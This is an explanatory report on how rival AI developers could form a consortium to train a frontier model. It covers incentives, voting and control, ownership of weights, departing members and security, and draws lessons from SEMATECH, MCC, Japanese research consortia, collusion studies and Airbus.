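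A similar problem arises in federated learning, in which organizations jointly train a model without exchanging their raw data. As in DiLoCo, each one sends its updates to a coordinator, which combines them. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) considers a coordinator that sees these updates and the resulting test scores but not how participants produced them. A participant may send an honest update, blur it to protect private data, or design it to score well without making the model more useful. Stronger privacy makes this kind of cheating harder to detect.

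If rewards depend on a public test, participants have a reason to train for that test. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend combining public and private tests, and spending a limited audit budget on the participants with the most scope for manipulation. Penalties must be high enough to deter cheating but not so high that they discourage honest participants from cooperating. In simulations and an experiment with small images of clothing, the results matched the theory. An AI consortium could fairly easily use private tests to check the data or code that members contribute, but these tests wouldn't reveal an idea that a member had never mentioned.

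### Making it pay to contribute

Karimireddy and colleagues showed that free-riding can eliminate the benefits of sharing data when all participants in federated learning receive the same model, according to *Free-Rider and Conflict Aware Collaboration Formation for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024).

Suppose the first million records are worth $3 million to each of three firms, the second million $2 million, the third $1.1 million and the fourth $0.6 million. Collecting a million records costs firm A $1 million, firm B $1.2 million and firm C $1.5 million. Working alone, A would collect three million records and the others two million each. If they pool their data and all get the full model, only A finds the third million worth its cost, so B and C wait for A to collect everything. The joint model ends up with three million records, as many as A would have collected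 alone.

Karimireddy and colleagues propose a remedy they call accuracy shaping, in which participants that contribute more get a more accurate model. To apply a similar rule to the five-firm example, suppose firms can pay any amount between 0 and 1, and a firm that pays half gets only half the value of the joint model. If the other four pay in full, the fifth firm's net gain is 1 if it pays in full, 0.4 if it pays half and 0 if it pays nothing. If every firm got the full model regardless of what it paid, the fifth firm would gain 1.3 by paying half and 1.6 by paying nothing.

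A consortium that trains with DiLoCo can't easily ration access, because every training site already has a full copy of the weights. It could instead train at a site that no single member controls and sell members time on the finished model according to what they contributed. It could also give small contributors an older version. Either way, the members would first have to agree on what each contribution was worth. That would be harder for a training method that nobody else has seen than for money or chips, because the method has no market price.

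Deposits reduce the gain from defecting. In the agreement that failed because the effective weight was 0.72 and the threshold 0.75, the later losses are worth about 2.57 and the gain from defecting is 3, so a penalty of 0.43 would be enough to hold the agreement together. The other members may stop sharing on suspicion, but they can keep a deposit only if an auditor proves the breach. Deposits are therefore a poor substitute for audits, because they must be larger when breaches are harder to prove. If the auditor succeeds half the time, the deposit must be at least 0.86. If the auditor succeeds one time in ten, it must be at least 4.3, which is more than the whole gain from defecting.

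Members can also exchange findings in smaller stages, so that each has less to gain by cheating once. If they share every three months instead of every year, the gain from cheating and the later losses per round both shrink to a quarter, so the threshold stays at 0.75. But the next round comes sooner, so the effective weight on it rises from 0.72 to 0.92, which is above the threshold. Sharing then lasts, provided that members can detect a defection within three months. A consortium could similarly release each new version of the model only to members that have delivered their latest contribution. Staging doesn't help much with a single decisive finding, because a firm can't hand it over in parts.

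If none of this gives members enough protection, they can share less. Oxley and Sampson (2004) describe narrowing an alliance's scope as a way to limit leaks when even a jointly owned company would not protect the partners enough. AI developers might pool public data, tests and a basic pretrained model, and keep their post-training methods to themselves. That would leave less to steal, but, as the Claude Sonnet scores showed, much of the recent improvement in models has come after pretraining.

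Some turnover may be unavoidable. Duso and Seldeslachts note that firms frequently join and leave American research joint ventures already under way. A consortium therefore shouldn't depend on keeping its original members, though each firm that leaves takes some shared knowledge with it.

Another approach is to keep competitors in separate groups. Chen and colleagues designed an algorithm that sorts participants in federated learning into coalitions under two rules: a participant benefits only if it also benefits someone else, and nobody helps its competitors, even indirectly through their partners. The algorithm first finds groups that contain no two competitors. Within each group, it keeps together participants whose data help one another, directly or through a chain of others. It then merges coalitions if this makes the members better off and breaks neither rule. If banks A and B compete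 in one region and banks C and D in another, A might join C while B joins D. Chen and colleagues proved that no further merger allowed by the rules would help any member, and their method compared well with nine earlier ones on standard datasets.

Under these rules, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could never be in the same coalition. Each could still work with organizations in other markets, such as a hospital or a carmaker, as long as those organizations weren't contributing to a rival's model. The coordinator would need to know who competes with whom, which isn't always clear in AI. Google, for example, is both a rival of Anthropic and one of its largest suppliers.

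## Who decides, who owns the model and who can leave

After the members of a consortium agree what each will contribute, they still have to decide what to build. In a single firm, the chief executive can make that decision quickly and overrule anyone who objects. Consortium members are independent companies, so they have to vote, bargain or delegate the decision. A firm that expects decisions to go against it will agree to contribute less.

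### From the budget to a failed run

Groups that receive EU research grants have a standard template for such rules, DESCA's *Model Consortium Agreement for Horizon Europe* (2024). According to BayFOR's *DESCA 2.1 released* (2026), research institutes, universities and companies across Europe use it. The template gives every member one vote, whatever it contributes. Two-thirds of the members must attend a meeting, and decisions need two-thirds of the votes cast, so in a group of nine, four members can decide for everyone if only six attend. However, a member can veto a decision if it can show that the decision would severely affect its work, costs, intellectual property or other legitimate interests.

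Under these rules, a member short of cash could block a larger training budget because its bill would rise. The other members could pay its share, but they would probably want more votes in return. In a single firm, a division can object to the budget but can't veto it.

Votes on the model's size and purpose can produce a bad result even when nobody uses a veto. Suppose three members put AI on phones and would each gain $100 million more from a small model than from a large one. Two others do scientific research and would each gain $400 million more from a large model. A simple majority would choose the small model, leaving the group $500 million worse off than with the large one. If a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, neither model gets enough. The two research firms could pay the other three to change their votes, but only if the members can find out how much each option is worth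 to the others.

*Cooperatives vs. Outside Ownership* (Hart and Moore, 1998) compares firms that their members run by voting with firms that have a single outside owner. In the paper's model, voting can fail when the median member wants something different from the average member. If all members rank the options in the same order, they vote unanimously for the best one. An outside owner makes the best choice under perfect competition, but otherwise tends to please the customers closest to leaving and neglect the rest. Since only a few firms make frontier models, neither arrangement is clearly better in AI. A consortium whose members want similar things from a model has the best chance of outperforming a single owner.

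Members have to agree on the training data before training starts. A trained model generally no longer needs its training data to function, as the law firm Sidley (2026) points out, so a member that objects later can't undo the data's effect by withdrawing it. A consortium also has to keep every member's promises to customers, while a single firm has only its own to keep. Under DESCA, members must sign separate agreements, where necessary, before they share personal data.

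Decisions about safety and release are the hardest to reverse. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that a group of governments jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Most decisions would need a simple majority, but deploying a model, releasing its weights or setting the basic values it learns would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members.

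A rule that helps cautious members stop a release doesn't help them stop a dangerous training run that is already under way. For that, a minority must be able to order a pause, but a member could misuse that power to gain time for its own rival model. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists pauses triggered by safety thresholds as one way AI developers could cooperate, but leaves the structure of a formal agreement to later work. In a single firm, managers who want to launch can overrule staff who want more tests.

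When a training run fails, members need a quick decision. The fastest formal procedure in DESCA is a written vote, which gives members at least 10 days to reply and up to 15 more to veto the result. If the idle chips cost $10 million a day, waiting 25 days wastes $250 million. DESCA is meant for grant-funded research and allows less formal decisions within each part of a project. A model consortium would similarly need a project head who can restart or abandon a run without a vote.

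The head of a project may be a bad judge of its cost overruns, because people running a failing project often want to continue it. Venture capitalists have a similar problem with start-up founders. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) cites research by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg showing that venture capital contracts often give investors control if earnings or net worth fall below a set level, and let founders keep or regain it if the company does well. A consortium could let its project head decide alone until spending was 20% over budget, and then let the members change the plan or close the project.

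### Hold-up by the member with the chips

No agreement can list every decision in advance, least of all a research agreement. Hart calls a contract with such gaps "incomplete", and he calls the right to decide what it leaves out "residual control". In Hart's theory, owning an asset means having residual control over it. If a contract doesn't cover spare chips, their owner decides what happens to them.

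A firm without control may be open to hold-up, in which its partner demands better terms after the firm has made an investment that is worth much less outside their relationship. Oliver Williamson emphasized this danger (Halonen-Akatwijuka, 2016). He argued that such investments are safer inside a single firm, but was less clear about the disadvantages of merging. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart identified one in 1986. A manager who loses control of an asset has less reason to think of improvements, because the new owner can take part of the gain.

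Suppose a cloud company owns 80% of a consortium's chips. A model developer in the consortium could spend $1 billion adapting its training software to those chips, which would raise its profit from the joint model by $1.6 billion before subtracting that expense. The contract guarantees chips for pretraining. Halfway through the project, the members discover that the model needs a much longer reinforcement-learning stage, which the contract doesn't cover. The cloud company can refuse to supply the extra chips unless the developer gives up part of its $1.6 billion gain. If they split the gain equally, the developer gets $800 million, less than it spent. A developer that expects this won't adapt its software, and the two firms together miss out on a net gain of $600 million.

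The table shows how the result changes if the developer has an alternative or controls the chips itself.

| | Developer's share of the gain, $ billion | Left after paying for the adaptation, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| **Software works only on the cloud company's chips** | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| **Software also works elsewhere, for a gain of 0.9** | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| **Developer controls the chips** | 1.60 | 0.60 |

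If the developer can get chips elsewhere, it is sure of $900 million and has to split only the remaining $700 million. Members that don't own the chips should therefore keep their software portable, even if it runs a little less efficiently. Giving the developer control protects its investment best, but the cloud company then has less reason to improve its data centres. The cloud company could also pay part of the adaptation cost in advance. That works only if the contract can specify the investment, and it is easier to specify how many engineers will work on the software than how good their work will be.

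The partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI, though not a consortium, shows how often such terms may need rewriting. OpenAI told investors that Microsoft was responsible for "a substantial portion of our financing and compute", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a ‘Risk Factor’ Ahead of Potential IPO*. Some of Microsoft's rights were due to end when OpenAI achieved AGI, which is hard to define. Microsoft (2025) announced in October that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

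That agreement lasted six months. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) insisted that its exclusive licence to OpenAI's models was unchanged. But OpenAI had signed a $50 billion cloud deal with Amazon, and Microsoft was reportedly considering legal action over it, according to Barchart's *OpenAI lists dependence on Microsoft as a risk*. In April, Microsoft (2026) announced that the licence would no longer be exclusive and that OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud company. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, and would no longer depend on how far the technology advanced, which the two companies might have disputed.

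Hart and Moore extended the theory to many assets and owners in 1990. According to the economics site VoxEU, they found that assets that are highly complementary in production should have one owner. Chips, training software and weights are of little use without one another, so this result favours a single firm or a consortium that owns all three itself. But ownership doesn't give control over people. In Hart's example, a power plant that buys a coal mine gains little if nobody can replace the mine's manager, who can still demand a large raise for cooperating. A few researchers who alone understand a training method could make the same demand of a consortium or a single firm.

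### What each member owns and may sell

DESCA calls what members bring to a project "background" and what the project produces "results". Each member owns the results it generates, such as a data-filtering program written by its engineers. Members own a result jointly only if nobody can separate their contributions. They would probably own a model's weights jointly, because every member's data and code can affect every weight.

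DESCA has two standard options for joint ownership. Under one, an owner that wants to use the result commercially must give the others 45 days' notice and fair compensation. Under the other, each owner can use the result as it likes and license it to outsiders without paying anyone. Free use is simpler, but it could start the price war described earlier, because every member could sell the same model and license it to other sellers. Requiring compensation would limit that competition, but if the members decide what is fair only after they have trained the model, they are open to hold-up again. For commercially valuable results, DESCA recommends a separate, detailed agreement.

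Members also need rules for the versions they fine-tune. If a bank trains the shared model on its own records and must give the improved version back, competing banks benefit from its work, so it has less reason to do the training. If the bank can keep the improved version, the shared model doesn't get better. As a compromise, the consortium could require members to return fixes for faults in the shared model but let them keep whatever they add for their own products.

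A contract can also separate the right to use a model from the right to know how its developer made it. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models, including their weights and fine-tuning code, were to run until 2032. Its rights to confidential research methods were to end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. A consortium could divide rights the same way, letting members sell the current model without teaching all of them how to build the next one.

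Some of what a consortium creates may not legally belong to anyone. Morgan Lewis' *Structuring rights to AI/ML outputs, insights and improvements* (2024) warns that ownership of intellectual property may be moot if AI created it without significant human involvement. As AI takes over more research, members would have to rely more on secrecy and on contracts, which bind only the companies that sign them.

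### Leavers and borrowed staff

Under DESCA, the members vote on the terms of a withdrawal, and the member that wants to leave can't veto the outcome. A member that breaks the agreement gets 30 days to fix the breach. If the breach is substantial and continues, the others can take away its vote, expel it and charge it for the extra cost of doing its work.

A model consortium would also have to decide whether members who leave keep the model. If they keep everything, including future versions, a member does best to leave as soon as a model is finished and let the others pay for the next one. If they lose everything, the others could use a member's chips for the expensive part of the work and then expel that member. A reasonable compromise is to let departing members keep the versions completed while they were paying, which would soon become outdated.

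A member that leaves with clear rights may still be unable to use them. Morgan Lewis asks what a customer could do in practice with a model's custom parameters after the relationship ends. If those parameters are a small addition to the shared model, they are useless without it. A member that expects to leave should therefore negotiate for a complete working copy of the model, including the software that runs it.

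Members can return chips and delete files, but the staff they lend to a consortium remember what they learn there. A firm that lends five engineers to a team of 100 provides 5% of the labour, yet those engineers may come home knowing how the whole project works. A contract can forbid them to copy code, but it can't stop them from avoiding mistakes they saw the project make. Members join partly to share knowledge, but this gives each of them a reason to choose people for what they can learn rather than what they can contribute. A consortium that hires its own staff avoids this problem but has to compete with its members for researchers.

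### Keeping shared weights secret

Suppose each site that stores the weights has a 5% chance of having them stolen in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft is then 23% with five sites and 40% with ten. If one of the five sites is careless and has a 20% chance of a theft, the total rises from 23% to 35%, so members depend heavily on whichever of them has the worst security.

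Forethought's proposal for a joint government project would encrypt the weights, if this proves technically feasible, and give each founding member one part. Nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. The proposal has nine founders, so a thief would need six parts. If each founder has a 5% chance of losing its part, the chance of losing six is about one in a million. But this mainly protects weights in storage, because a computer normally has to decrypt a model to run it, and anyone who breaks into that computer could take the whole model. Four founders could also keep the model from everyone else by refusing to agree.

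The proposal would also give the leaders of all founding countries access to switches that shut down the project's data centres, as a safeguard against the host country seizing the centres. But if each country could use the switches alone, each could threaten a shutdown whenever it wanted better terms.

Members can't divide research methods into encrypted parts in this way, because researchers need to understand the methods. The usual protection is to tell fewer people. Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, a plan for a European AI laboratory, suggests tiers of membership to protect sensitive technology. Members in the lower tiers learn less, so they have less reason to pay.

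Having to compensate the others gives small members only a weak incentive to be careful. DESCA limits what a member owes the others to one or two times its share of the project's costs, unless it acted deliberately or with gross negligence. A member with a 2% share of a $5 billion project would owe at most $200 million if a careless mistake let the weights leak. Keeping the weights at one site and selling members time on the model, as suggested earlier for rationing access, would also reduce the risk of a leak. Members would then have access similar to that of a single firm's customers, but would still have a say in how the model develops.

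### Four ways to organize a consortium

Equal partnership, as in DESCA, reassures firms that fear domination by a larger member, and it suits followers of similar size. But a member that contributes ten times as much as another gets the same vote, so members have little reason to contribute more than the minimum. Vetoes also slow decisions.

A consortium can also have a lead firm and junior members. The satellite organization Intelsat, founded in 1964, had a similar structure, though its members were countries. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1% of the votes, based on expected use, and an American company, COMSAT, managed the system. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the votes, so the United States had to win some European support. For budgets, contracts and launches, the extra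 requirement fell to 8.5% if members hadn't agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held that share, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, most decisions were unanimous, and Intelsat had global coverage within five years.

Forethought argues that partners can get most of the benefits of a joint project by influencing only a few decisions, while the leader runs it day to day. This keeps a single chain of command and gives the leader a reason to join. However, the junior members depend on the leader, and the leader risks losing its position once its partners have caught up. Intelsat's founders had agreed to renegotiate, and the terms that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40% and took the management away from COMSAT. A leading AI developer that expected similar treatment might refuse to teach its partners.

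Members can instead set up a jointly owned company. This puts the chips, software and weights under one management, which makes it harder for one member to demand better terms by withholding something the others depend on. In Japan, SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda have each taken more than 10% of a new AI developer, according to the 2026 news report *SoftBank, Others Set Up New Firm to Develop High-Performance AI*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that SoftBank and NEC will develop the model and Honda will be the first to use it, in self-driving vehicles. These owners mostly sell different products and services, so they have less reason to fear sharing a model than competing chatbot companies would.

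One drawback of a jointly owned company is that its owners have less reason to give it their best ideas, because they no longer control what happens to those ideas and the company may grow into a competitor. Joint ownership also doesn't guarantee joint control. The Decoder's *Steel giants, automakers, and banks plan to build Japan's answer* describes the same venture as a SoftBank unit in which eight other corporations have invested. If SoftBank makes the decisions, the arrangement is closer to a lead firm with junior members.

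Finally, a sponsor can pay for most of the project. This removes much of the free-riding problem and lets the sponsor decide quickly, but the other members then depend on its plans. Interconnects suggests that NVIDIA could cut back its open models if they began to compete with its biggest customers. Members can protect themselves by asking the sponsor to set aside several years of funding and to give them the training code and data, so that they could continue without the sponsor.

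### Single firms disagree too

People within a single firm also have different aims. Founders may care more about their vision than about profit, while investors may put profit first. Research and product teams compete for the same chips.

A chain of command does not always prevent governance failures or protect a firm's partners from the consequences. OpenAI is the clearest example. In November 2023 its board suddenly dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back in charge within days. Cafétech in English's *An amicable split between OpenAI and Microsoft* describes the episode as a wake-up call for Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, which realized how risky its dependence on OpenAI was and set up its own AI division.

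Single firms do have an advantage when such disputes end with someone leaving. If a board and a chief executive fall out and one of them leaves, the company still owns its chips, data and weights, whereas a member that leaves a consortium after a dispute may take most of the chips with it.

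## What earlier industrial consortia achieved

Most of the arguments so far rest on economic models. Economists have tested parts of them on real consortia, mainly in electronics, by measuring members' research spending, patents and market shares. These measures don't show whether a consortium built a better product than the leading firm. The best evidence on that comes from Airbus, which caught up with Boeing but needed about thirty years and a great deal of public money.

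### SEMATECH

In the mid-1980s, Japanese chip makers were quickly taking market share from American ones. Fourteen American companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, responded in 1987 by forming SEMATECH, a consortium to improve how American firms make chips. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, put its budget at roughly $200 million a year, of which the Defense Department paid just under half. Members also lent about 220 of its 400 technical staff, for 6 to 30 months each.

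SEMATECH didn't design or sell chips, and members could do whatever research they liked on their own. Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Since members typically spent about a tenth of their sales on research, the fee was at most a tenth of a typical member's research budget. The limits favoured large firms. A company with $50 million in chip sales would have paid 2%, and one with $5 billion would have paid 0.3%.

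SEMATECH's members first planned to learn production together. The Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989) described a plan to make memory chips on a factory scale with 0.8-micron technology, then move to 0.5 microns in 1990. But the consortium soon shifted towards paying equipment makers to build better machines. These projects took about $130 million of its $233 million budget in 1991, up from less than $30 million two years earlier. Better machines probably suited competitors because every member could use them without revealing how it made its own chips. Three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that SEMATECH had abandoned advanced production methods to hand out grants to suppliers.

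SEMATECH also had to decide what non-members would get. Originally, a supplier that developed a machine with SEMATECH's help couldn't sell it to non-members for a year. Suppliers and non-members objected strongly, and SEMATECH suspended the rule in late 1991. Members could still get new machines six to nine months early, much like the early access Lambert suggests for an AI consortium.

American chip makers recovered, but it is hard to say how much SEMATECH contributed, because the dollar fell at about the same time, a trade agreement limited Japanese competition, and demand shifted from memory chips towards microprocessors. Members' willingness to pay is better evidence that they found SEMATECH useful. After federal funding ended in 1996, members contributed more than they had before, according to *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003).

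### Less duplication or less effort?

Irwin and Klenow estimated how SEMATECH changed its members' research spending. They compared research spending as a share of sales for members and non-members, using accounts from 71 American companies, including six of the founding members, between 1970 and 1993. They adjusted for each company's age, its usual level of spending and industry-wide changes from year to year.

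Members' research spending rose after SEMATECH opened, from 10.5% of sales to 11.4%, but non-members' rose much more, from 7.4% to 11.3%. After adjustments, Irwin and Klenow estimated that membership lowered research spending by 1 to 1.8 percentage points of sales. If the reduction was 1.4 points, the six members would have spent about $300 million a year more on research without SEMATECH.

They concluded that members had stopped duplicating one another's work, which saves money without reducing what anyone learns. But spending also falls if each firm cuts its own research and waits for the others' findings, as in the earlier model of firms that share results without a joint budget. The firms then make fewer discoveries.

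Public money could also explain part of the fall in members' research spending. If SEMATECH's research had replaced an equal amount of members' own research, members would have saved the roughly $100 million that the government paid. Less duplication or less effort would have to explain the rest of the estimate, at least $200 million. Members' profits rose relative to non-members', but cutting research raises profits in the short run whatever the reason for the cut. Productivity would have been a better test, but it varied too much from year to year to show an effect.

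Sharing research can also increase spending on it. Flamm and Wang give an example in which two firms must finish some preliminary work before each can start its own project. The preliminary work costs $60 million, each firm's project costs another $50 million, and the result is worth $100 million to each firm. Neither would start alone, because it would spend $110 million to gain $100 million. If they split the preliminary work, each spends $80 million and both go ahead. Total research spending rises from zero to $160 million, with no work duplicated.

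Flamm and Wang also found serious errors in the original study. Twelve of the 71 companies weren't directly involved in making or designing chips, and one published estimate of a 1.04-point fall should have been 0.01. When they compared the six members only with other broad chip producers, the estimated fall was between 0.2 and 1.4 points and no longer statistically significant. Adding specialized chip makers made some estimates significant again. With more companies and data up to 1998, most estimates were still negative, but the margins of error were often very large. SEMATECH probably reduced its members' research spending, but the $300 million figure is much less certain than it looks.

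Flamm and Wang also describe John Horrigan's study of how share prices reacted to SEMATECH's technical announcements. Members that both made chips and used them in their own products, such as IBM, gained a lot, while members that only made chips gained little. This fits the earlier argument that companies benefit most from a shared technology when they don't compete to sell it.

### Japanese consortia

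Branstetter and Sakakibara (2002), in *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, studied company consortia that the Japanese government helped to set up between 1980 and 1992, with usable data on about 145. For each one, officials at the Japanese patent office identified the patent classes closest to its goals. Branstetter and Sakakibara then counted members' patents in those classes before, during and after the project, and compared them with patents from similar firms that hadn't joined. They also counted the firms' American patents, because Japanese firms usually applied abroad only for their most promising ideas.

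When Branstetter and Sakakibara allowed for fixed differences between firms and consortia, consortium members' gain in American patents was only about 5%. In the simplest comparison with non-members, members had about 63% more patents in the target classes than predicted, but this gap already existed in the year a consortium started, before joint research could have achieved much. Firms had probably joined consortia in fields where they were already expanding.

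The timing of the patents suggests that members also held back discoveries. Many consortia required firms to assign them any patents from the joint research. Members' advantage over non-members fell to about 14% in the eighth year, then jumped to 86% in the ninth, when most consortia had ended and firms could keep their patents. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that firms delayed patenting until then, though members may also have needed time to build on what they had learned.

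Branstetter and Sakakibara measured the potential for spillovers by how much members' patent portfolios overlapped, because they expected firms with similar portfolios to learn more from one another. They measured rivalry by how often members sold in the same markets, using 591 narrowly defined markets. They estimated that consortia with one standard deviation more technical overlap produced about 14% more American patents per member, and that those with one standard deviation more rivalry produced about 8% fewer. The result for technical overlap held up in stricter tests, but the one for rivalry often didn't.

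Frontier AI developers score high on both measures, since they use similar methods and sell similar products. The Japanese data provide little evidence about such a combination because the average member competed with each partner in only 17% of its markets. Two chatbot companies would compete in nearly all their markets, so rivalry could do much more damage than the 8% figure implies.

Consortia also did better when they focused on basic research, which leaves members more room to develop different products. Spending more had little measurable effect. Branstetter and Sakakibara take this as a sign that a consortium's design matters more than its budget, but they acknowledge that they may have measured spending badly. They had to assume that consortia divided their budgets equally among members and years, and they couldn't see what firms spent on their own parallel research. In frontier AI,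 where experiments need enormous amounts of compute, a small budget would be a much more serious obstacle.

### Joint research and collusion

When firms' engineers meet to discuss research, the firms could also use the meetings to agree on prices. Economists can't observe secret agreements, so they have looked for indirect signs of them.

One way to test whether firms use research ventures to collude is to look at what happened after 1993, when the US Justice Department made amnesty automatic for the first company to report a cartel that the government wasn't already investigating. This made collusion riskier, because any member could escape punishment by confessing first, but it didn't make joint research less useful. If firms joined research ventures only for the research, the change shouldn't have affected how many joined.

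Goeree and Helland (2010) introduced this test in the working paper *Do research joint ventures serve a collusive function?*. Sovinsky (2022), in a journal article of the same title, applied it to ventures formed between 1986 and 2001. After the change, the probability of joining a venture fell by 41% among computer and chip manufacturers, 34% among telecommunications firms and 33% among oil refiners. The size of the fall depends heavily on how one defines a market, ranging from 21% to 90% for computer and chip manufacturers.

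Anything else that discouraged research ventures in the mid-1990s would produce the same result in this test. Sovinsky points out that Congress extended legal protection to joint production in 1993, which should have made ventures more attractive. This makes the fall more suspicious, but it doesn't show that any particular venture fixed prices.

In *Collusion through Joint R&D* (2010), Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts looked at market shares instead. If joint research makes members more efficient, they should take customers from outsiders. If members use the venture to collude, they should restrict sales to raise prices and so lose customers to outsiders. A fall in members' market share therefore suggests that collusion has outweighed any gain in efficiency.

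Duso and colleagues took 785 ventures that American firms registered between 1985 and 1999 and matched about a thousand members to their company accounts. Firms that joined ventures without any direct competitors gained 3.4 percentage points of market share. Firms that joined ventures with competitors showed no clear change on average, but the result varied with the number of competitors they met across all their ventures. The quarter of firms with the largest networks lost 2.8 points. Duso and colleagues estimate that networks become a problem when they include at least 18% of a firm's direct competitors. Sovinsky reports that their revised version, published in 2014, finds an average fall in market share for firms that joined ventures with competitors.

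Large ventures might also lose customers because they are hard to manage. To check this, Duso and colleagues looked at large networks of firms that didn't compete, and found that their members gained market share. Or firms may join large ventures because they are already losing customers. Duso and colleagues tried to correct for this by predicting who would join from firms' earlier patents and size, but no such correction is perfect. A consortium of trailing AI developers would raise the same question, because its members might lose market share to the leader whether or not they colluded.

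The industry categories were broad, with a median of 34 firms, so the 18% threshold doesn't apply directly to AI. But if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are one another's only direct competitors, each firm in a consortium of any two of them would be working with half of its competitors.

### The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation

Ten American computer and chip companies founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) in 1982, five years before SEMATECH. They feared a Japanese plan for a "fifth-generation" computer that would imitate human thinking, and hoped to pool their money for long-term research. Multinational Monitor (1984) reported a planned budget of $50 million to $100 million a year. The National Academies later put the figure at about $55 million, almost all of it from private companies.

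According to Texas Monthly's *Is MCC Obsolete?*, the founders expected members to lend researchers who would take the results back to their companies. But members wouldn't lend their best people. MCC's first chief executive, Bobby Inman, refused the ones they offered and hired about 90% of the researchers from outside. Many were talented academics who knew little about what the members needed. The members were also reluctant to describe their technical problems in detail, because their competitors might hear about them.

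MCC's good research often went unused. It sent members reports that few people read. Members' own researchers who came to review its work sometimes saw MCC as a rival for their budgets. A Honeywell vice president complained that the company had spent more than $16 million in the early years and got nothing for it.

MCC also made some bad bets. It wrote most of its chip-design software in Lisp, which researchers then considered the programming language of the future. No member adopted it, and a new industry of software companies soon made MCC's design tools redundant. The hardware division did better. An engineer with twenty years' industry experience ran it for five years, and it made useful progress on packaging and connecting chips.

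MCC's members could leave individual programmes, and some did so quickly. The Scientist's *Defections Plague MCC's Superconductivity Venture* reports that six original members left the superconductivity programme in little more than a year. MCC's third chief executive resigned in March 1994. In *He Built It, But They Didn't Come*, Jerry Werner (1994) wrote that he thought the resignation had left MCC "rudderless". By then MCC had shortened its research timetables and turned to government contracts, which soon supplied almost 40% of its budget. It ceased operations in 2000.

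### Airbus

Airbus was far more ambitious than SEMATECH or MCC because its members set out to build and sell a finished product. It began in 1970 as a partnership between a French and a West German manufacturer, and Spanish and British companies joined later. American firms dominated the market for large airliners, and no European company could easily afford to challenge them alone. The first Airbus, the A300, entered service in 1974 and sold poorly for several years. In 2003 Airbus delivered more aircraft than Boeing for the first time.

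Each Airbus partner built different parts of the aircraft. Britain made the wings, for example, and France the nose section. A joint organization in Toulouse sold the finished aircraft. This arrangement avoided two of the problems that a model consortium would face. A partner that made only wings couldn't leave and sell its own copy of the aircraft. And because the partners sold through a single outlet, they didn't compete the price down to cost.

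However, the partners were both owners and suppliers, which gave them a reason to overcharge. If a partner with a 20% stake charged $10 million too much for its wings, it gained $10 million as a supplier and lost only $2 million as an owner. The partners also kept their costs secret from one another, which made it hard to know where to save money.

In 2001 the Airbus partners turned their partnership into a single company. EADS, a merger of the French, German and Spanish partners, held 80%, and Britain's BAE Systems held 20% until it sold its stake in 2006. The old divisions remained at first. German and French engineers designed the A380 with incompatible versions of the same software, so some of the wiring didn't fit, which delayed deliveries by up to two years.

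European governments paid for much of the early development through "launch aid", loans that Airbus repaid from sales of the aircraft. If an aircraft sold badly, the governments bore much of the loss. In 2011 the World Trade Organization's appeals body ruled that much of this support was an unfair subsidy that had harmed Boeing. The US government put the support covered by the ruling at $18 billion. A year later the same body found that Boeing had also received unlawful subsidies. Airbus therefore shows that a consortium of followers can catch up with a leader, but not that private companies could have done so with their own money.

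### What carries over to frontier AI

The three consortia differed in what they shared, how quickly their work became outdated and how much governments paid.

| | SEMATECH | MCC | Airbus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What members shared** | Production tools and methods | Long-term research | A finished product |
| **How long results stayed useful** | A few years | Sometimes less than the project took | Decades |
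| **Public money** | Nearly half until 1996 | Very little at first | Large loans for new aircraft |

SEMATECH is the best precedent for sharing the tools used to build models. AI developers could jointly improve data-centre equipment, training software and tests without revealing their most valuable methods. That could save them money, but it wouldn't necessarily help them overtake the leader, because suppliers would soon sell the leader the same improvements.

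MCC's failure seems to contradict the finding that Japanese consortia did best with basic research. One likely reason is that Japanese firms often ran their own research alongside the joint project, so they had people who understood the results and wanted to use them. An AI consortium would also need members with active research teams, which limits how much they could save by pooling staff.

Airbus is the closest precedent for a joint frontier model, but it could sell its products for much longer. It built A300s for more than thirty years, so an aircraft that arrived late could still earn money for decades. A frontier model that arrived two years late, as some A380s did, would have almost no value, because developers replace their best models within months.

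Frontier AI also costs far more than the earlier consortia's work. SEMATECH's annual budget would pay for less than two days of Anthropic's computing at its 2026 rate, or about five days after adjusting for inflation. The $18 billion in support that governments provided to Airbus over several decades would last less than six months. MIT's *DARPA Consortia analysis and recommendations* (2022) concludes from earlier chip consortia that budgets must match a project's goals and stay stable for more than five years. AI developers would find it hard to promise such a budget while the leader's spending on compute is growing so quickly.

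All of this evidence also suffers from selection bias, because firms and governments choose when to form consortia. American chip makers formed SEMATECH when they were doing badly, so some of their recovery might have happened anyway. Japanese officials picked companies that were already good at research, which makes their consortia look more productive. Statistical corrections help when there are hundreds of firms to compare, but Airbus is a single case, and people remember it because it succeeded. In 1973 CII of France, Siemens of Germany and Philips of the Netherlands formed Unidata to challenge IBM in computers. It collapsed two years later, after France decided to merge CII with a company under American control.

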